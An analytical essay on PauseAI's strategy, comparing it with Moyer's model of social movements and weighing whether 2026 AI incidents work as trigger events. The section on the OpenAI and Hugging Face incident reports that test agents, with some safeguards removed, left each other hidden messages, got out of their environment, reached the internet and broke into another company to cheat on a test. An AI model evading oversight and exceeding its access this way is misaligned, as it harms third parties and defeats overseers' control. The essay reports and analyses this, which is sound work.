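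Any added risk of harm must be subtracted from this figure. The movement can help in this way only if a usable event occurs, but it can discredit AI safety even without one. If it made governments three percentage points less likely to adopt another equally valuable policy, the net gain would be one point. At five points, PauseAI would be doing more harm than good.

The 10 percent also depends on other people's work. It could be a 20 percent chance that experts and a draft treaty are ready when the event comes, multiplied by a 50 percent chance that the movement then does its part. If policy organisations doubled the chance of being ready, the chance of conversion would double both with and without a movement, and the gain from preparation would rise from four points to eight. This is what da Rui and Fournes mean when they say that the roles compound.

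The gap between 10 percent and 2 percent affects the result most and is the hardest number to estimate. Earlier movements provide decent evidence that existing groups help produce protest after an event, but much weaker evidence that these groups change policy.

### Two tensions with Moyer

Moyer expected success to take years or decades. Da Rui and Fournes hope to reach critical mass in two to three years, and Fournes is more than 80 percent confident that PauseAI could build a large and effective movement in under two years with ten times its resources. These claims are about the size of the movement, so they do not strictly contradict Moyer, who thought take-off could happen within a year or two. But Moyer expected a long majority stage to follow, and PauseAI doesn't think the world has time for one.

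*One year of PauseAI UK* describes a hopeful scenario in which protests double in size every seven months until a million people march in Westminster and the prime minister agrees to open negotiations. Starting from 300 people in February 2026, that rate gives about 730 by late November. The 1,000 people at the November rally would put PauseAI slightly ahead of schedule, if the two protests are comparable. But even at the scenario's rate, protests would not reach a million people until late 2032. A shocking event could greatly speed up this growth, which is why the moment of the whirlwind is so important to the strategy.

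Public opinion is one good reason to think the AI safety movement could progress faster than Moyer's model allows. Wiblin (2026) says in *Feel powerless about AI risk?* that large majorities in the United States, Europe and Australia already believe AI is advancing dangerously fast. By Moyer's percentages, a movement reaches that level of opposition in its sixth stage, so a shocking event might work more like Selma than like Montgomery. But Wiblin adds that the issue is not yet extremely important to these people, and Moyer's percentages measure how many people object to a policy, not how much they care. The majority behind the Selma marchers had also lived through a decade of civil rights campaigning, whereas most people worried about AI have never been asked to do anything about it.

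If the surge comes and no treaty follows, Moyer's model predicts the discouragement of stage five. Da Rui and Fournes list five ways their movement could fail: reinforcing the idea of a race with China, looking anti-technology, drifting or being captured, becoming associated with violence, and taking money from better projects. They do not list discouragement after a failed surge, which seems a serious omission for an organisation that tells its supporters they have days to act and may not get another chance.

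The other tension concerns civil disobedience, which Moyer assigns to rebels and which his take-off stage depends on. PauseAI has chosen the role of change agent instead, and its marches are legal and orderly. Others would have to stage the equivalent of the lunch-counter sit-ins, most likely the anti-AI groups that PauseAI keeps its distance from.

PauseAI has a reasonable defence of its plan to avoid rebels. Moyer never required one organisation to play every role, and a group that wants to brief members of parliament has good reasons not to get arrested. European campaigners against GM food also won major changes without large crowds, though some of them destroyed crops. But a division of labour requires some coordination, and PauseAI currently has no clear plan for working with rebels when a trigger event happens.

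### The case against building a movement

In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, Anton Leicht argues that organisers could damage the public support they already have. Politicians pay attention to a few thousand protesters because they see the protest as a sign of what millions of voters think. If wealthy donors turn out to have paid to organise it, politicians have less reason to see it that way. Leicht's example is the US Senate's 2025 rejection of a proposed ban on state AI laws. He thinks 99 senators voted against the ban because the opposition looked genuine, and that the ban's supporters would have had an easy answer if AI safety funders had organised the phone calls.

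Da Rui and Fournes reply that money only pays for training and tools, and can't buy the trust between volunteers and the people they know. This is a fair answer for local groups, but less convincing for Activoice. Da Rui and Fournes argue that representatives notice constituents who take the time to work out whom to write to and what to say, but the tool saves supporters most of that time, so a legislator could easily dismiss their emails as an organised campaign.

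Opponents have begun to make the accusation Leicht predicted. Eastman (2026), in *Manufactured AI Panic Hits the Streets, Complete With T-Shirts, Marching Robots*, used it against protests in September 2026. It does not seem to have turned voters against regulation. Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, reported the following month that political committees favouring AI safety had become major election funders. Leading the Future, a rival committee that started with more than $100 million to discourage regulation, had received no new donations in the previous quarter. But election spending is poor evidence of how legislators regard protesters, so Leicht could still be right about that.

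Leicht also expects a backlash against moderate experts. Research on environmental protest suggests that radical groups can help moderate ones if the public sees them as clearly separate. He doubts that the public would see this separation in AI safety, where the two often share funders and few outsiders know the difference. PauseAI tries to protect itself by keeping its message moderate and refusing alliances with groups that might harm its reputation. This protects PauseAI from groups more radical than itself, but Leicht is worried about the harm PauseAI could do to more moderate policy organisations.

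Leicht's objection about drift has more evidence behind it. Useful AI policy changes as the technology does. He points out that a movement built around a pause at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, would now have an unworkable demand. He expects such a movement to keep its old demands or turn to more popular causes, such as jobs and the environment. A founding director of PauseAI Australia, commenting on the strategy post, estimated that about half the people who join care much less about extinction than about other complaints against AI. The wider public seems to feel the same way. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* recounts a randomised trial of 3,467 British adults, run by Social Change Lab in March 2026, in which human extinction was the AI harm that made people least willing to act. PauseAI has since run a campaign that starts with jobs and then introduces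 catastrophic risk.

Da Rui and Fournes believe these newcomers can be won over. They write that people who came to the London march because of present harms "converged on the pause ask of their own accord" at an assembly afterwards. Another participant disputes this, recalling that the organising groups had agreed on the demand beforehand and that people at the assembly mostly listed their separate concerns. PauseAI's structure protects it better against gradual drift, because chapters must not contradict the charter and a single demand is easier to keep fixed than a list of policies. However, this also makes the demand harder to change if it becomes outdated.

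PauseAI's supporters also argue that a popular movement about AI will appear whatever they do, and that it is better to have a group inside it that cares about catastrophe. Events in late 2026 support this argument. The partners in the Irreplaceable campaign's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* on 20 October included the climate group Sunrise Movement and the union National Nurses United, and in December Extinction Rebellion helped lead hundreds of people through London. Leicht feared such coalitions because most of the partners have other priorities. He would prefer separate organisations for young people, workers or artists, each with its own narrow demands. These groups may well win particular laws with less risk, but they seem unlikely to win a treaty to halt AI development. The case for Leicht's alternative therefore depends partly on whether anything less than a pause would be enough.

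A commenter on the strategy post relayed a further objection, that skilled political actors could take over the public pressure PauseAI creates. AI companies might set up a sham body for self-regulation and get seats on the panel that decides which research is allowed. They could then block their competitors while continuing their own work under an exemption for safety research. The precedent given was the Interstate Commerce Commission. The US government created it to restrain the railways, but the railways may have ended up using it against competitors.

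PauseAI answers that a clear demand is hard to tamper with, that policy experts can close loopholes in advance, and that it can teach members to recognise industry tactics. Other readers noted that companies can capture any regulation, including rules negotiated in private, and that a captured regime might still slow the race. These replies show that co-option is a poor argument for doing nothing, but the danger remains. Companies would probably seek exemptions in the details of a treaty, and PauseAI leaves those details to reformers, who, according to Moyer, tend to settle too early. The movement would need enough expertise of its own to notice a bad treaty and enough independence to oppose it.

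Da Rui and Fournes consider violence the most dangerous of their five failure modes, with catastrophic damage unless the movement reacts quickly. PauseAI requires nonviolence, explains the moral and strategic reasons for it to members, and promises to dissociate itself publicly from anyone who advocates violence. Da Rui and Fournes also plan for the possibility that opponents will stage an attack in PauseAI's name, which resembles the infiltration Moyer warned of. The federation's rules give PauseAI real control over its chapters, but none over a stranger who attacks a data centre after reading that humanity has only months left. A prompt condemnation might not stop the public from linking the attack to PauseAI.

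## Whether AI incidents work as trigger events

PauseAI's strategy depends on an AI incident that alarms the public, and many people in AI safety expect one. They call it a "warning shot", a smaller failure that people take as evidence of a larger danger. Holly Elmore, who founded PauseAI US, thinks they expect far too much of it. In *The myth of AI "warning shots" as cavalry* (2025), she argues that a disaster persuades only people who are ready to understand it, and that it would usually cause confusion.

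She gives three conditions for an effective warning shot. People have to know already that the information it provides would confirm that AI is dangerous and needs urgent action. They have to recognise it quickly, and it has to point to an appropriate next step.

Her example of failure is an AI system that controls the machines in intensive care units and decides that costs and suffering would fall if the patients were dead. Several thousand people die, but the news comes out one hospital at a time. One hospital blames a power cut and another a faulty software update, while lawyers look for explanations that protect their clients. A victim's family suspects murder. By the time investigators find the real cause, much of the public has settled on a different one or lost interest, and the AI industry may try to suppress the finding. Some people who accept the finding argue about end-of-life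 care instead. The next such incident worries people less because the story is familiar.

Elmore proposes teaching people a general outlook on AI in advance, since nobody can predict the exact incident. She thinks the benefit of a warning shot will be "directly proportional" to this preparation. Her best example, ChatGPT, doesn't quite support that. She says it was a good warning shot because almost everybody believed that computers couldn't talk like that, but no campaign had taught them to believe it. In Pew Research Center surveys, the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38 percent in December 2022, just after ChatGPT's release, to 52 percent the following summer. A vivid event can apparently change opinion without much preparation. Turning that concern into lasting policy is harder. Stefan Torges, a reader of the essay, observed that ChatGPT prompted a flurry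 of policymaking but that not much of it lasted.

Another reader replied to Elmore by quoting a more basic objection from the pseudonymous writer Gwern. Gwern was writing about Sydney, the persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which threatened users in early 2023, and argued that a warning shot "is a conclusion, not a fact or observation". Because nothing terrible happens in a near miss, people can disagree about whether it was a narrow escape or proof that the danger was exaggerated, as they still do about the nuclear near misses of the Cold War. Microsoft patched Sydney and users joked about it. Gwern compares this to industrial accidents, where staff get away with many small failures and come to regard them as normal.

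Gwern expected early AI failures to look amateurish, even adorable. The most serious incident of 2026 did not.

### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, announced that an intruder had broken into some of its systems. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), autonomous AI agents carried out the entire attack over a weekend. They reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but the company found no tampering with the public models it hosts. It had informed the police and did not know whose model the agents used.

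Five days later, OpenAI admitted that the agents were its own. OpenAI (2026) explained that it had been testing how well its models could hack, with some safeguards removed, and that the models had got out of the test environment to look for the answers.

A fuller account followed on 26 August, in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). During training in May and June, agents that should have worked separately found ways to leave each other messages and reach the internet. One internal team noticed some of this in late May. On 4 July the agents' activity crashed an internal service. Security staff repaired it and testing resumed, but those leading the response did not understand what the agents had been doing. Within days the agents were communicating again, and they broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI's own monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, three days after Hugging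 Face had publicly disclosed the break-in.

Fournes gives the same outline in PauseAI's August essay *Into the endgame*, with some different details. He writes that researchers resumed work "having just discovered that their AIs had gone rogue". By OpenAI's account, the people who handled the July crash had not realized this, and the break-in happened during testing, not training. Fournes may have written before this fuller account appeared. It is more damaging than his in one respect, because it includes warning signs that a team saw in May, which he does not mention. He also writes that OpenAI had decided to continue training more powerful systems, but OpenAI reports that it paused a major stage of training for its latest models and that its largest planned run was still on hold in late August.

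The incident met Elmore's first condition fairly well, at least for people who had heard the warnings about AI agents escaping human control. Recognition took longer. For five days Hugging Face could only guess that somebody had used a jailbroken commercial model or an unrestricted open one. The delay was much shorter than in the hospital example, and it ended because the responsible company admitted responsibility. But the details then came out in stages over five weeks.

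Elmore's third condition was not met, much as Gwern would have predicted. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and concluded that it needed better monitoring, isolation and alignment training. Safety filters on commercial models had blocked Hugging Face's investigation, so the company advised defenders to have a capable model they could run themselves. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, wanted "broad access to AI for every defender". Fournes concluded that governments must halt development.

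OpenAI also reported some reassuring findings. When it repeated the test with ChatGPT's usual setup, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold. It found that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. A legislator could read OpenAI's account as evidence of a fixable security lapse or of a company that had lost control of its models.

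### Claude Mythos and Jacob Coxon

Anthropic's release of Claude Mythos earlier in the year was a weaker candidate for a trigger event, because the news was about the model's capabilities and nobody had been hurt. PauseAI used the release to brief volunteers and reported no new recruits. The US government acted more forcefully in June, when it briefly banned the related model Claude Fable. Elmore called the ban "a partial pause in one swoop" in *Overton window shift amnesia*. The ban came a month before the year's most alarming incident.

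Jacob Coxon's resignation in September attracted far more public attention than either. Coxon wrote on X that AI's own developers sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". The post had more than 115 million views within a day, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), and Forlini (2026) reported more than 150 million a day later. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, asked why it had spread so widely when others had already given much the same warning.

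Moyer's emphasis on exposing deception offers a plausible answer. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quoted Coxon accusing executives and senior researchers of softening their language for the press while expressing fear privately. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, then publicly agreed and put the chance that AI kills everybody within a decade above 10 percent. The newsletter The Rundown AI thought this reply made the thread spread. Coxon had also left Anthropic two months before his shares would have vested, so it was harder to accuse him of promoting the company. OpenAI, by contrast, had admitted its own incident, which left campaigners less to expose.

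Despite Forlini's complaint, Coxon did propose a course of action, a coordinated slowdown that might require a temporary ban on improving AI models. But only companies and governments could carry it out, so readers could not copy it the way people copied the lunch-counter sit-ins.

PauseAI's influence on the resignation is uncertain. In an August essay, Fournes had urged employees of AI companies to quit and blow the whistle, and Coxon did so a few weeks later, but there is no evidence that he had read the essay. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic researcher’s resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* (2026), he said he resigned because of the prospect of AI systems that improve themselves.

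### Protest turnout

The incident and the resignation did not lead to large crowds in the following weeks. De Simone counted close to 100 people at a PauseAI US rally in Washington in April, before either event (*A future worth fighting for*). Nine days after Coxon's post, about two dozen people protested outside a technology conference in San Francisco (Torrez, 2026, *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*).

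| Date in 2026 | Protest | Turnout |
|---|---|---|
| February | March past AI companies' offices, London | about 300 |
| 13 April | PauseAI US rally, Washington | close to 100 |
| 17 September | Rally outside the Dreamforce conference, San Francisco | about two dozen |
| 20 October | Freeze AI walkout, outside OpenAI in San Francisco | about two dozen |
| 20 October | Freeze AI walkout, one New York campus | dozens |
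| 21 November | PauseAI rally | around 1,000 |

The October walkout is the closest thing to Moyer's repeated local campaign. It took place in 50 American cities and college campuses, according to KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now’* (2026). News 12 Westchester's *Students across New York join nationwide ‘AI freeze’ walkout* (2026) reported dozens of students at one site. If every site drew two dozen people, as the one outside OpenAI did, about 1,200 took part nationally. The sit-ins spread by imitation, whereas one national organisation, Irreplaceable, planned the walkout for a single day.

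Climate activists, civil rights leaders and national unions launched the Irreplaceable campaign in August, after the Hugging Face incident but before Coxon resigned. The campaign put Hubinger's estimate of the extinction risk on its page for the walkout. The resignation therefore gave an existing campaign something to use, as Social Change Lab's account of trigger events would predict. It is less clear that the risk of extinction motivated the protesters, since those outside OpenAI held signs against the power of technology companies and the amount of water data centres use.

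The best evidence of growth is PauseAI's November rally, which was more than three times the size of the February march. But PauseAI had spent the nine months in between recruiting, and the rally came more than ten weeks after Coxon's post and four months after the Hugging Face incident. The turnout therefore doesn't show how much the post or the incident contributed.

The most ambitious planned protest, a March on Washington for a treaty banning superintelligence, appears not to have taken place. *March to Stop Superintelligence*, a page promoting the march under the name of the AI risk book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, asks people to attend only if 100,000 others pledge to come too. At the end of May, 1,056 people had pledged, about one percent of the target. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) was still recruiting on the same terms in August. One pledge for every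 1,500 views of Coxon's post would have met the target, although some views were repeat visits or came from people on other continents.

The organisers chose the pledge threshold because they think a small march would send the wrong message. This protects them from an embarrassing turnout, but gives supporters nothing to do until the movement is large. The organisers allow for a sudden event by promising at least a month's notice unless an emergency pushes pledges over the threshold.

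### Official action

Hugging Face's disclosure put OpenAI under pressure to explain itself. Fortune (2026) described demands from security researchers, executives and "just about everyone in the AI industry". OpenAI responded with its reports and its pause in training. Street protest had little to do with this. OpenAI's agents had broken into another firm, so OpenAI had to answer to that firm and its own customers with or without protests.

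European officials moved more slowly. In October, Euronews reported in *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) that the European Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models had also escaped from testing. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that formal investigations could begin in December and lead to fines of up to 3 percent of yearly sales. Lawyers disagree about whether the EU's AI Act covers these incidents (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). The EU adopted the Act in 2024, so officials were applying an existing law. This supports the idea of preparing in advance, though a regulator did the preparing rather than a protest movement.

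Other developments came soon after Coxon's resignation. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter* reported on 29 September that the United States and China had begun a dialogue on AI, and on 13 October that six AI companies had signed an accord with the White House. In the November elections, American voters favoured candidates who backed AI regulation, according to the Center for AI Safety. Given the timing, the resignation may have hastened some of these developments, but it is unlikely to have started them, because governments rarely arrange talks between rival powers in three weeks and the candidates had been campaigning for months.

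### How AI incidents differ from Moyer's cases

Moyer's trigger events usually had victims whom the public could picture, such as Rosa Parks or Ninoy Aquino. The main victim of the Hugging Face incident in July was a technology company that lost some internal data. Families have sued AI companies over suicides that followed conversations with chatbots, but those cases support protecting vulnerable users rather than a treaty on the most capable models. Data centres have neighbours, and protesters can occupy their sites, as they did at the Seabrook nuclear plant. Americans held nationwide protests against data centres in July, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78*. Such protests usually take more than two weeks to organise, so the Hugging Face incident probably didn't cause them.

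The incident also had no obvious villain. OpenAI was responsible, but nobody there had ordered an attack, and the agents were trying to cheat on a test. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* quoted Delangue saying "we strongly believe there was no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part. The two companies then worked together on the investigation. A trigger event loses much of its force when the victim publicly excuses the company responsible within a week.

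Many people who worry about AI also use it every day and like it. This need not prevent a movement. Black residents of Montgomery depended on the buses, and their dependence made the boycott powerful. But bus passengers experienced segregation on every journey, while ChatGPT's users noticed nothing during the July incident. The incident did not affect OpenAI's customer data or products, and the company never intended to release the model mainly responsible. A boycott of ChatGPT would therefore put pressure on OpenAI's income without affecting the activity that caused the incident.

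The hardest difference to overcome is that PauseAI wants an international treaty, while most of Moyer's movements needed to change one government's policy. His best precedent for PauseAI is the campaign against the nuclear missiles that NATO announced in 1979. Protest spread through several democracies, and in 1987, eight years after the announcement, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to eliminate missiles of this type, although the Soviet government had allowed no comparable movement at home. The protesters' share of the credit is disputable, since Mikhail Gorbachev's rise to power also mattered.

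Fear can also push rival countries to compete rather than cooperate. Within a year of the Soviet Union launching the Sputnik satellite in 1957, Congress passed a large education programme, and the space race began. Alarmed Americans did not ask for a joint halt to rocket development. An AI incident that Americans blamed on China, or that revealed how useful AI agents are for hacking, could easily have the same effect.

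### A worried majority before take-off

In Moyer's model, a clear majority forms only after take-off, but majority concern about AI seems to have come first. In 2024, 77 percent of Americans had little or no trust in businesses to use AI responsibly. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, called for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public supports it. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) presented the call together with the institute's polling, in which 64 percent of Americans agreed with the proposal and 5 percent preferred the status quo.

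It is hard to dismiss both figures, although distrust of business is not the same as opposition to a policy, and the institute had an interest in the result of its own poll. Both figures predate the Hugging Face incident and Coxon's resignation, so they can't show whether either event changed anyone's mind. Testing that would require asking similar samples the same question shortly before and after each event.

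If most people were already worried, a trigger event had less to reveal. The July incident may have roughly matched what they already suspected, which would help explain why it produced so little protest. They lacked a reason to put AI ahead of other issues. Elmore argues that this is changing quickly. When she began organising in 2023, AI safety experts in Berkeley told her that the public did not care enough about AI and that extinction was too strange a subject for politics. In June 2026 she wrote that Americans ranked the danger of AI above abortion and guns, and that Mitt Romney, the former Republican presidential candidate, had called extinction risk "our highest and most urgent national priority". The ranking does not show which danger people had in mind, and many may have been thinking of their jobs. Still, if she is right, AI became much more important to the public without any disaster.

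Advocates add that the concern is real but unorganised, so it shouldn't be expected to produce large protests by itself. This fits the events of 2026, when a post with 150 million views led to rallies of two dozen people. It also fits Three Mile Island, where some opponents stayed out of the protests because they knew of no active group. But turnout would be just as low if people who told pollsters that AI frightened them didn't care enough to give up an evening for it. After the next incident, PauseAI could help test these explanations by comparing recruitment in towns with an active chapter and similar towns without one. If lack of organisation is the problem, the towns with chapters should gain many more volunteers.
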